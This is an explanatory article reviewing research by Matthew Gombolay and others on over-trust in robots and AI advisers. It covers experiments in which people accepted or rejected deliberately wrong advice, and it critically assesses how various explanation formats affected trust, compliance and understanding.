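# Matthew Gombolay on explanation, trust and over-trust in human-robot interaction

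## Over-trust, how it is measured, and the first hospital study

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people work with robots and respond to them. One of the field's long-standing concerns is over-trust, in which a person trusts a machine more than its reliability warrants and may follow it when it is wrong. People can also trust a machine too little and lose its help by ignoring it when it is right. Both problems arise with any artificial adviser, whether it is a robot that speaks or a program that shows suggestions on a screen.

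Matthew Gombolay, a roboticist who works on this problem, is an associate professor of interactive computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to his faculty profile, Georgia Tech's *Matthew Gombolay*. He and his students and colleagues have studied how an adviser can lead people to accept its good suggestions and overrule its bad ones, including whether giving reasons helps. The group is still working on this. In the dissertation abstract printed in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Manisha Natarajan* (2026), Natarajan, one of his doctoral students, lists miscalibrated trust among the causes of poor teamwork between people and robots.

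### Trust as an attitude, compliance as an act

Researchers in this field treat trust as an attitude and measure it with questionnaires. In *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues use John Lee and Katrina See's (2004) definition, under which a person trusts an agent when they expect it to help them reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Compliance is the behavior of accepting an adviser's suggestion, whether it is right or wrong. Accepting a wrong suggestion is inappropriate compliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an adviser matches the adviser's reliability.

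Suppose a robot gives ten suggestions, seven right and three wrong. Ann accepts all ten, so her compliance is 100 percent. Her inappropriate compliance, which counts only the wrong suggestions, is 3 out of 3, also 100 percent. Ben accepts the seven right ones and one wrong one, so his compliance is 80 percent and his inappropriate compliance is 1 out of 3, or 33 percent. Ann handled seven suggestions correctly and Ben nine. The overall compliance rate alone would not have shown this, because someone who accepted five right suggestions and all three wrong ones would also have 80 percent compliance but would have caught none of the robot's mistakes.

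A trust questionnaire reveals even less. Ann and Ben may both rate the robot six out of seven when only one of them checks its suggestions, and the rating won't show the difference. It is also impossible to tell whether a six is too high without knowing how often the robot is right. People may also act against their attitude, for instance by following an adviser they doubt because they have no time to think. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both how much people trusted automation and how much they used it, and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low.

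Behavior is also ambiguous. Ann might accept every suggestion even if her trust is perfectly calibrated. If she cannot tell the robot's right suggestions from its wrong ones, and would get fewer than seven out of ten right alone, accepting everything is her best strategy. Inappropriate compliance is therefore good evidence of over-trust only when the person had some way to spot the error.

### The robot in the smoke

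The experiment that did most to draw attention to over-trust in robots also came from Georgia Tech, but from a different group. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard, Alan Wagner and two colleagues published it in 2016 as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, and had each follow a robot to a conference room. The robot was labeled as an emergency guide, and a hidden researcher steered it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

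While the volunteer was in a conference room with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. The robot, now lit in red, pointed toward an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway the volunteer had entered through. All of the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed before, although Robinette had expected them to abandon one that had already failed them. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some obeyed when it directed them toward a dark room blocked by furniture. Wagner concluded that people think robots "know more about the world than they really do".

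Several explanations fit this result. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure, and in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot after it made mistakes. Since every volunteer met a robot, the experiment also leaves open whether people would have followed a voice from a loudspeaker as readily. Wagner later studied the effect of explanations. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd when it explained itself. This helps people if the robot knows the way out, but makes matters worse if it does not.

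*Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reviews several other experiments on the separate effect of a physical body. Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) found that people were more willing to carry out unusual requests from a robot in the room than from the same robot on video. Leyzberg and colleagues (2014) found that people solving puzzles took more advice from an embodied robot. But most of this research used robots that gave good advice, so extra compliance looked like a benefit. To test whether a physical body leads people to trust a robot too much, an experimenter has to make the robot give bad advice on purpose and compare it with a computer that gives equally bad advice. Participants in the earlier experiments were also novices, with little expertise to weigh against the robot's.

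### Good and bad advice on a labor ward

Gombolay made that comparison while he was at MIT, working with the roboticist Julie Shah and clinicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues published the first version in 2016 as *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*. The figures below come from the 2018 journal article, which increased the number of participants from 17 to 24.

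The study was set on a labor and delivery floor, where a resource nurse decides which nurse looks after each patient and which bed each patient occupies. These decisions depend on one another, patients arrive and progress unpredictably, and an optimal plan can't be computed in real time. Experienced nurses can do the job but find it hard to explain how they weigh the considerations, so the team had a program learn from what nurses did. Seven resource nurses worked for two and a half hours in a simulation of the ward, originally built as a training tool, and made more than 3,000 decisions.

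The program turned each decision into a set of comparisons. If a nurse chose assignment *a* when *b*, *c* and *d* were also possible, the program took the difference between the features of *a* and those of each rejected alternative (type of patient, type of bed, whether the bed was occupied, how many patients the nurse already had). These differences served as positive examples, and the same differences with the sign reversed served as negative examples. The team used them to train a classifier *f*(*a*, *b*), which returns 1 if *a* should take priority over *b* and 0 if not. To give advice, the program summed *f*(*a*, *b*) over all rivals *b* for each possible assignment *a* and recommended the assignment with the highest total.

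To generate bad advice, the program used the same calculation but recommended the assignment with the lowest total. It chose at random between two ways of doing this. The first considered all assignments and often recommended something impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. The second considered only feasible actions and recommended the worst of them, such as sending a patient to triage after an operation.

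Twenty-four physicians and registered nurses, 23 of them women, then played the resource nurse in four ten-minute runs, each simulating four hours on the ward. None of them had helped to train the program. In two runs the advice came from a Nao, a small humanoid robot that stayed in one place and gestured as it spoke, and in the other two it came from the computer. Both used the same synthetic male voice and showed the advice as text. Each adviser gave good advice in one run and bad advice in the other, and the two runs of the same quality were consecutive. Nobody told the participants which kind they were getting. They clicked to accept or reject each suggestion and filled in a questionnaire after each run.

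Gombolay and colleagues define a Type I error as accepting low-quality advice (inappropriate compliance) and a Type II error as rejecting high-quality advice. The two labels are swapped in the article's table of error rates, so the percentages here follow the article's definitions and raw counts.

| Response to advice | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) |
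| Good advice rejected (Type II) | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 27 of 203 (13.3%) |
| Bad advice accepted (Type I) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |
| Bad advice rejected | 178 of 204 (87.3%) | 193 of 214 (90.2%) |

The article reports that participants accepted 90 percent of good advice, but that figure is for the robot alone; for both advisers combined, it is 89 percent. Gombolay and colleagues note that acceptance does not prove the advice was good, and they had obstetricians and labor-ward staff review the learned policy as a separate check. Participants rejected 371 of 418 bad suggestions, so they did not obey wholesale as people had in the fire experiment.

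The evidence comparing the robot with the computer is weaker. Neither difference in error rates is statistically significant (p = 0.34 for accepting bad advice, p = 0.24 for rejecting good), but with only 24 people, this is weak evidence that there is no difference. If every suggestion is treated as independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference in bad advice accepted runs from about 3 percentage points less with the robot to 9 points more. The true uncertainty is probably larger because each person made many decisions. Gombolay and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether two rates are close enough to count as the same. They report that one of the two error rates passed, but it is unclear which because the labels are switched.

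They put more weight on what happened when the quality of advice changed between the second run and the third. People who got bad advice from the computer accepted 17.6 percent of it if they had just had good advice, and 6.7 percent if this was their second run of bad advice from the computer. With the robot, the rise was smaller and not significant. People also wrongly rejected more good advice after a run of bad advice, and the error rate was again highest with the computer. They present this as a benefit of embodiment. Gombolay (2017) went further in his doctoral thesis, writing that a physical robot leads expert users to more appropriate trust and reliance than a computer does.

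The counts behind this are small. In the third run, people accepted 9 of 51 bad suggestions from the computer and 7 of 49 from the robot, and they rejected 9 of 50 good suggestions from the computer and 7 of 56 from the robot. The reported p-value for the computer's rise, 0.036, comes from a one-sided test. The two-sided test used for the article's main comparison would give about 0.07, which is not significant at the usual threshold. In another test, on participants' average rates, the computer after the change was the worst of four cases (p = 0.002). But two of the other three cases date from before the change, so part of that result may reflect the change itself rather than the adviser's body. The better-supported finding is that a run of good advice leaves people vulnerable for a while when the advice turns bad. By the fourth run, with the advice still bad, they accepted only 3 of 55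 suggestions from the computer and 5 of 52 from the robot.

On the questionnaires, participants reported more trust after good advice than after bad, averaging 5.17 and 3.22 on a seven-point scale, but they trusted the robot and the computer almost equally, at 4.22 and 4.16. They liked the robot better, though this did not make them more likely to follow its advice. They rated it higher than the computer on seven of 37 questions, including whether it could be a friend and whether it seemed like a social being, and rated the computer significantly higher on none.

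Their views of the robot also changed less between good and bad advice on three questions, about deceptiveness, suspicion and security. Gombolay and colleagues welcome this as tolerance of the errors that any service robot will sometimes make, and a hospital trying to introduce one might agree. But it is worse for calibration, since people should become more suspicious when a robot starts recommending occupied beds. The evidence is weak (each p-value is just under 0.05, and there were 37 questions), but it suggests one way a likable robot could keep people's trust after its advice no longer deserves it.

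A simulator test of this size can show that experts are able to resist a talking robot when they can recognize its mistakes. But some of the mistakes were glaring, no patient was at risk, and each run was over in ten minutes, so the test doesn't show whether a tired nurse would catch a subtle error in the third month of using a mostly reliable robot. Gombolay and colleagues call for a study over days and weeks. They also demonstrated the robot on a real ward, where three staff members put ten queries to it in three hours. Seven queries succeeded, and the other three failed because of background noise. The demonstration showed that the system could run on a ward, but it was too brief to test trust.

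### Human likeness, accountability and warnings

The Nao differed from the computer in several ways at once, since it was physically present, had a humanlike shape and moved. After Gombolay moved to Georgia Tech, he and Natarajan studied such attributes separately in *Effects of Anthropomorphism and Accountability on Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (Natarajan and Gombolay, 2020). Anthropomorphism here means how humanlike a robot seems, and accountability generally means having to answer for a decision. According to Natarajan's summary, their experiment examined how trust in robot teammates, and dependence on them, vary with the robot's perceived human likeness, the type of support it gives and its physical presence.

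Natarajan and colleagues later cited this work for the claim that people's dependence on an agent often correlates with their trust in it. Patton and Wickens's review found low correlations, but both findings can be true. Trust and acceptance tend to rise or fall together when an experimenter makes a robot better or worse, as they did on the simulated labor ward. But among people using the same robot, those who trust it most are not necessarily the most compliant.

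Human likeness may also affect trust and reliance differently. In the first experiment of *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants gave higher trust ratings in a human condition than in AI and robot conditions (standardized effect 0.16, p = 0.01), while the effect on reliance was not significant (0.12, p = 0.07). The two estimates are too close to conclude that human likeness changes attitudes but not behavior. Waiting had a much larger effect on trust than human likeness did (−0.73).

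Warning people that a robot may be wrong may not be enough to prevent over-trust. In a more recent experiment, researchers at the University of California, Merced, including Colin Holbrook, had people make simulated life-or-death decisions alongside a robot that gave random advice. They told participants beforehand that the robot had limited abilities and could be mistaken. About two-thirds still changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024). The figure might have been higher without the warning, but a general warning doesn't help people tell which suggestions are wrong. Giving reasons for each suggestion might, and in 2022 Andrew Silva, Gombolay and colleagues published a study of how explanations affect people who work with an artificial agent.

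## The 2022 comparison of seven kinds of explanation

Explainable AI, or xAI, is a set of methods for giving people reasons for a system's output. These reasons may not reflect how the system reached that output, since a program can attach a plausible sentence to a decision it made in some other way. Researchers had proposed many of these methods by 2022, but they had not tested all of them on people, and they usually tested only one at a time. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation in one experiment, which also included a group that received no explanation. They measured how people rated the explanations, how much they trusted the agent giving them, how many questions they answered correctly and how often they took the agent's advice.

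### Nine right suggestions and five wrong ones

The 286 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read short passages about imaginary people and answered a four-option question about each, with a suggestion from a virtual agent. The agent appeared as a picture of a Nao, the robot used in the labor-ward study. Participants first answered five practice questions without explanations, one of them with wrong advice, so they would know the agent could make mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the eight groups and taught them how to read their kind of explanation.

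One of the questions was about Carl, who has the same drink every day. He arrives at work stressed by his commute and goes to the break room to chat and calm down, "not needing any more stimulation". The options are tea, coffee, whisky and soda, and the passage points to tea. The agent gave wrong advice on this question. The examples in the last column are written as if it had suggested coffee. They illustrate the formats and are not the study's own wording.

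| Kind of explanation | What participants saw | Example for "coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A sentence citing the most relevant feature of the passage | "Carl has this drink in the break room at work." |
| Counterfactual | The second-likeliest answer, and what would have to change to make it the answer | "If Carl were at home in the evening, the answer would be tea." |
| Decision tree | A flow chart of three true/false checks | At work? True. Every day? True. Morning? True. Coffee. |
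| Probability scores | A table with a probability for each option | Coffee 85%, tea 10%, soda 5%, whisky 0% |
| Crowd-sourced | A sentence giving the share of experts who chose the answer | "85% of experts chose coffee." |
| Case-based | Three short earlier scenarios with their answers | "Dana has a drink at her desk each morning: coffee." (and two more) |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each feature of the passage | Break room 0.6, every day 0.3, commute 0.1 |

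The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves and refined them in pilot studies. This kept a badly built method from lowering its group's results, but the experiment therefore compared formats, and a real system might produce much worse explanations in the same formats.

The agent was wrong on five of the 14 main questions, and each wrong suggestion came with an explanation that supported it. To catch the error, a participant had to notice that the explanation fitted the passage badly, or already know the answer. Someone who accepted every suggestion would score 9 out of 14, or 64 percent. (The article gives the agent's accuracy as 70 percent, but that figure includes the practice questions and an introductory example.) To score higher than nine, a participant had to correct more wrong suggestions than the number of right ones they rejected.

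Two details of the procedure affect how to read the results. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and their running score. The researchers also told them that a different agent was advising them each time, and changed the picture and name to match, to keep people from adjusting to one agent's record. This makes the final trust rating harder to interpret, because participants were rating a series of unfamiliar agents.

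### A questionnaire about explanations

To measure perceived explainability, Silva and colleagues compiled a 30-item questionnaire, partly from earlier ones. It covers whether people understand the explanations, can use them and could repeat the agent's reasoning. Participants rated statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning" from 1 to 7. With negatively worded items reversed, the total can range from 30 to 210. Everyone filled it in after the practice questions and again at the end, so the researchers could adjust for how generously each person rated to begin with.

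The group that received no explanations answered the same items, including "The explanations were useful," and averaged 158, or more than 5 per item. The score therefore reflects something besides the quality of the explanations. These participants may have treated the suggestions as explanations or given a general opinion of the agent.

The researchers also cut the questionnaire to 14 items in three groups using factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Items within each group agree well with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, is between 0.81 and 0.83), but this does not show that they measure explainability. The five items in the first group are negatively worded and the other nine are positively worded, so the first group may partly reflect how people respond to negative statements. The researchers chose the 14 items using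 answers from the same participants and left testing on new people to later work.

### Ratings differed, behavior did not

| Group | Perceived explainability (out of 210) | Trust (out of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Case-based | 172 | 66.2 |
| Language | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | 167 | 61.8 |
| Crowd-sourced | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| No explanation | 158 | 63.1 |
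| Probability scores | 145 | 61.3 |

Probability scores rated significantly worse than each of the other six kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals were the only kind to rate significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.012). On the 14-item version, the only significant difference reported is between counterfactuals and probability scores.

Probability scores and crowd-sourced explanations showed the same percentage for the suggested answer, but the crowd-sourced version put it into a sentence about experts and left out the percentages for the other three options. People rated the crowd-sourced version higher although it contained less information. Silva and colleagues suggest that a sentence about experts lets people imagine why the agent chose its answer, whereas a bare probability does not.

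The groups did not, however, differ significantly in trust, accuracy, or the number of suggestions they accepted, whether right or wrong. Four of the seven groups given explanations trusted the agent slightly less on average than the group given none.

These null results are limited evidence that the groups did not differ. With groups averaging about 36 people, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The measure of inappropriate compliance also used only five answers per person. The article does not give the groups' acceptance rates, so readers can't tell whether the rates were nearly identical or too variable for a difference to be detected.

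### What the correlations can and cannot show

The article's most prominent findings are correlations across all participants. People who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more (a rank correlation of 0.56) and answered slightly more questions correctly (0.15). A correlation of 0.15 is very weak, since one measure accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in the other.

Neither correlation shows that adding explanations raises trust or accuracy. If half the people in every group were generous raters who gave everything a six, and half were harsh raters who gave everything a four, perceived explainability and trust would correlate perfectly even if the explanations had affected neither. Accuracy could also have influenced the ratings. Participants watched their score build up before they filled in the questionnaires, so someone who finished with 12 out of 14 had a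 reason to rate the agent and its explanations highly.

The comparison between groups avoids these problems because participants were randomly assigned to explanations, but its results for trust are inconclusive. Counterfactuals raised perceived explainability by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with no explanation. If perceived explainability drove trust as strongly as the correlation suggests, trust should have been about four points higher in the counterfactual group. It was 1.6 points higher, but with groups this small, the data are compatible with a true difference of either four points or zero.

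The data support the conclusion that people who find an agent understandable also tend to trust it. Silva and colleagues say early on that they did not investigate causes, but they go on to make causal claims. They conclude in their discussion that explainability "significantly improves performance", and they close by citing support for explainability improving trust.

### Agreeing with wrong advice

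Participants also rated how far they agreed with each suggestion, and an appendix reports the results on a scale where scores above zero mean agreement. When the suggestion was wrong, the decision-tree group still agreed with it slightly on average (10.76), while the feature-importance and language groups disagreed (−13.71 and −13.51). Both differences from decision trees were statistically significant. A flow chart in which every check leads to the answer may make a wrong answer look better supported than a single sentence does.

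But the decision-tree group did not accept significantly more wrong suggestions than the others. Five of the eight groups disagreed on average with wrong advice, and Silva and colleagues infer that people may accept a wrong suggestion even when they disagree with it. They conjecture that the agent's confidence misled people, since it never said it was unsure. They add that participants who had just got a question wrong may have lost confidence in themselves. On this view, people feel some pressure to comply, and the researchers suggest that an agent should remind users that it can be wrong or make itself easier to challenge.

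People may accept advice they disagree with, but group averages can't establish that they do. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 70, so even with an average of −13, many people may have agreed with the wrong suggestion and accepted it for that reason. To show this, the researchers would have to count the answers in which a person disagreed with the suggestion and still accepted it, and the article doesn't include that count. Agreement and acceptance were positively correlated overall (0.41).

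Silva and colleagues kept the analysis of these ratings out of their main results because a single item is a less dependable measure than a full scale. The test also treats about 1,400 ratings as independent, although each person contributed several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, as it was in the labor ward study.

### Do explanations make over-trust worse?

The article gives two different answers to this question. According to its results section, neither the kind of explanation nor perceived explainability affected how often people accepted advice. But its section on societal impact says that several kinds of explanation may increase reliance on an agent even when it is wrong, and warns that xAI could lead experts to make more mistakes.

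The experiment does not support that warning. The only result pointing toward it is the agreement rating for decision trees, which measures what people said, not what they accepted. That rating also compares decision trees with two other kinds of explanation, so it can't show that explaining is worse than not explaining. The researchers detected no effect of explanations on compliance in either direction, though their experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. In a later driving experiment, Silva, Schrum and colleagues did find that the type of explanation changed inappropriate compliance (*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, 2025).

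The 2022 article presents its warning as a generalization of earlier research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). It summarizes that research as showing that people were more likely to agree with a tool that gave explanations, even when the tool was wrong. The 2018 findings were narrower. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, the researchers asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants also saw how the model calculated them, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom.

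For ordinary apartments, people who could see how a simple model worked followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a more complex one. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because it was more accurate than they were. But the model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and in the first, second and fourth experiments, people who could see how it worked corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

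In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference was no longer significant when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload is the cause, and that people busy with the model's numbers overlook what is strange about the apartment. If so, the remedy is to direct attention to the unusual case, and removing the explanation is only one way to do that.

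The harm in those three experiments was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 of a standard deviation, judging by the reported test statistics. The 2022 experiment had little chance of detecting an effect that small between two of its groups, so its null result neither contradicts nor confirms the apartment experiments.

### Measuring usefulness instead of approval

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* that studies of explanations should not rely on trust at all. They propose judging an explanation by whether it helps people do a task. Everyone does the same task with the same machine, but a randomly chosen group does it without the explanation. They also recommend measuring how well the people and the machine each do alone. They think trust should grow from experience with a system that works. Designing explanations to raise trust directly, which they compare to "metric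 hacking", could hide what a system can really do.

The 2022 study meets much of this standard, since it had a group without explanations and recorded accuracy. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have scored nine out of 14, the same as the agent. But no group answered the questions without the agent. The questions needed little more than common sense, so people might have scored above nine on their own. If so, the agent would have been no help with or without explanations. Davis and colleagues would count the lack of a significant difference in accuracy as falsifying the claim that the explanations were useful. That is too strict for groups of 36, but the result gives no reason to think the explanations helped.

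The best experimental support for the objection to ratings comes from research on empty explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practiced choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security benefits. Everyone saw the correct age after each answer. One group also got an informative explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another group got an empty explanation, such as that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run, and a third got none. All three groups then took a test without help.

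People who received informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who received empty explanations and 2.87 for those who received none. Their error was significantly smaller than the empty-explanation group's. They also earned significantly more bonus pay, which rewarded close answers, than the group with no explanations, but their error was not significantly smaller than that group's. Yet people were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were informative or empty. The same team had found a similar pattern with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025).

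People who did better on the Social Security test also rated the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between these ratings and accuracy was 0.32). This fits the suspicion that people in the 2022 study rated the explanations partly by how well they themselves had done. However, the experiment provides no direct evidence about over-trust, because the agent never gave wrong advice.

Two newer studies found a similar gap between opinion and performance. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) report that explanations changed how predictable a system felt to people but not how accurately they predicted it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users valued and looked at the explanations but did not accept the recommendations significantly more or less often.

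Ratings are still useful because people may refuse to adopt a system they dislike, however accurate it is. Schuff and colleagues found that people who felt better able to predict the system did predict it better, while those who trusted it more predicted it worse. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, suggest measuring both trust and reliance.

Measuring both would still not show whether explanations improve trust calibration. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) says that researchers have to vary how trustworthy the system is and see whether explanations help people trust the better version more and the worse one less. The comparison of seven kinds of explanation could not test this because the agent was right nine times out of 14 in every group.

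## When the explanation people prefer is not the one that helps them

Besides approval and performance, an explanation can change how well a person understands a machine. Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict what the machine will do next. Someone might enjoy an explanation and learn nothing from it, or learn a lot but lose working time reading it. Gombolay and his colleagues measured more than one of these effects in several experiments, and the explanation that did best on one measure often did worse on another.

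### A teammate that shows its rules

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a four-level, 89-part house in the video game Minecraft with a computer-controlled teammate. The teammate could gather materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build. The two could not talk, and they exchanged materials through a chest.

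The teammate first guessed what the person was doing, then chose its own action. Each step used a small decision tree with two layers of checks and four possible outcomes. In some rounds the person saw one or both trees at the bottom of the screen, with the active branch highlighted. In others they saw only a short phrase giving the outcome, or no explanation.

In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched the game, and the researchers interrupted every two minutes to ask questions. Both the phrase and the tree helped people understand how the teammate was making its current decisions, but only the tree significantly helped them predict what it would do next.

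The second experiment tested whether this understanding made people faster. Its 30 participants, aged 18 to 23, had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They built the house alone, then three more times with what they believed were three different teammates, although all three ran the same program. Their solo times fell into two clusters, which the researchers labeled experts (17 people) and novices (13).

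Novices finished significantly sooner with the phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display covered the teammate's guesses about them as well as its own choices. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the display takes attention, and that experts gain little from it because they can already anticipate a helpful teammate.

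This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure attention. The experts' slowdown was only just significant (p ≈ 0.04), and the researchers divided people into experts and novices after looking at the data. The builders didn't answer the comprehension questions, so we can't tell whether the tree failed to inform them or informed them but slowed them down too much.

Participants' ratings of the teammate did not match their building times. Overall, they rated it as more intelligent, closer to them and a better partner when it showed its tree than when it showed nothing. Those who saw only the tree behind the teammate's own choices also trusted it more. Since the program was the same each time, this extra trust could have corrected too little trust or moved people toward over-trust. The experiment can't show which happened, because the teammate never gave advice that a person should have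 rejected.

### Predicting what a car will do

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, compared understanding with approval more directly. They gave a fuller account of the same experiment in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (2024). They recruited 231 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a fixed set of rules, which each person saw in one of four formats:

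- a decision tree
- a paragraph generated from the tree with a template
- a simplified and indented version of that text
- a program made of if-else statements

All four contained the same information, so any difference in results should come from the presentation.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and, for each, predicted what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 0.2 to 1, then made the same four predictions again with the explanation in front of them.

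The main score measures the improvement. A correct prediction counts as plus the confidence rating and a wrong one as minus the rating, and the score is the total after the explanation minus the total before it:

score = Σ *c*ₐ*δ*ₐ − Σ *c*_b*δ*_b

Here *c* is confidence, *δ* is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and the subscripts *a* and *b* stand for after and before. Someone who was wrong with confidence 0.6 and then right with confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points on that clip.

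People who saw the tree correctly predicted about 1.3 more of the four clips than people who saw the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those who saw the basic text. Yet participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree. The mismatch was even clearer with the program. People found it harder to use than any other format and less useful than the simplified text, but it improved their prediction scores by 1.4 points more than the simplified text did. One participant said the program made them "second guess" their first choice.

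Tambwekar and Gombolay's summary, that people preferred language to trees, is broader than their results. People did not find the tree significantly harder to use than either text, and the format had no significant effect on trust. The preference appeared only in the ratings of usefulness, and only for the simplified text.

The tree's advantage may not extend to everyone either. Among people with little computer science experience, scores with the simplified text improved by 2.2 points relative to scores with the tree. The tree's reported advantage over that text was 2.5 points, so the tree may have helped these people only slightly more than the text did. They were the majority, since only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience.

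Everyone received an explanation the second time, so the experiment compares explanation formats but can't show how much people would have improved just by seeing the clips again. It also measured how well people predicted the car's behavior, without asking them to accept or reject advice. Someone who can predict a crash has a reason to take the wheel, but the experiment did not test whether they would.

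### A car that gives wrong directions

In the driving study by Silva and colleagues, people did have to accept or reject advice. The first experiment had 30 participants with an average age of 24. Each directed a simulated self-driving car through a seven-by-seven city grid. At every intersection, the car suggested a direction and gave a reason, and the person decided where to go. A small map showed the car and its destination, but roadblocks that moved between tasks made the obvious route unreliable.

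About 30 percent of the time, the car suggested the opposite of the best direction. The reason it gave in those cases always cited something irrelevant, as in "clear skies could impair our cameras", whereas a sound reason concerned the route or an obstacle on it, such as a construction project. The researchers taught participants this rule, showed them examples and told them to do the opposite of what the car suggested when they saw a faulty reason.

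The reasons came as a sentence, a decision tree or a feature map, a picture of the street with the important regions highlighted. The active branch of a faulty tree ran through an irrelevant check, such as one about the weather, and a faulty feature map highlighted the sky. After two practice tasks, each person completed three tasks with each format.

| Measure | Language | Feature map | Decision tree |
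|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Most liked | Second | Least liked |
| Inappropriate compliance | Less than with feature maps | More than with language | No significant difference reported |
| Time to decide | Faster than with trees | Faster than with trees | Slowest |
| Consecutive mistakes | More than with trees | More than with trees | Fewest |

On average, language was both the most popular format and a good one, but it was not better on every measure. The count of consecutive mistakes is relative to each format's total, so the result for trees means people using them were less likely to follow one mistake with another. Silva and colleagues think trees made it easier to work out what they had missed. People may also have been more careful because trees took longer to read.

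When the researchers grouped people by their favorite format, they found no sign that people did best with the one they liked. This evidence is weak, because most of the 30 people probably favored language, which would have left few in the other groups. But it gives designers no grounds for assuming that people will choose the format that best helps them catch errors.

The researchers noticed that some inappropriate compliance came from people who recognized a faulty reason but still accepted the suggestion because it pointed toward the destination. They hoped that "this time it will be right". A clearer explanation would not have helped them because they had already found the error.

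### A sign of error that people could learn

The 2022 comparison of seven kinds of explanation, which found no significant effect on compliance, gave people no fixed sign that a suggestion was wrong. In the car experiment, a single rule separated good advice from bad. A person who accepted every suggestion would go the right way about 70 percent of the time, while one who applied the rule perfectly could go the right way every time without knowing anything about the city. The car experiment therefore tested how easily people could find a known warning sign in each explanation format.

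Each person also used all three formats, which made differences easier to detect because the comparison did not depend on whether one group was more careful than another. The experiment shows that language led to less inappropriate compliance than feature maps, but not that either was better than a suggestion with no explanation, because nobody drove without explanations.

### When checking is worth the effort

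In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. On this view, an explanation reduces inappropriate compliance (which they call overreliance) only if it makes checking much easier. It doesn't help on easy tasks, where people can check the answer without it, or when it is as hard to follow as the task, because people then have no reason to read it.

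They tested this in five studies with 731 people in total. In the main task, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path passed through a wall.

Highlighted paths made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, but they reduced inappropriate compliance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50). The researchers had expected an effect in medium mazes too. Writing the same path out in words ("left, left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

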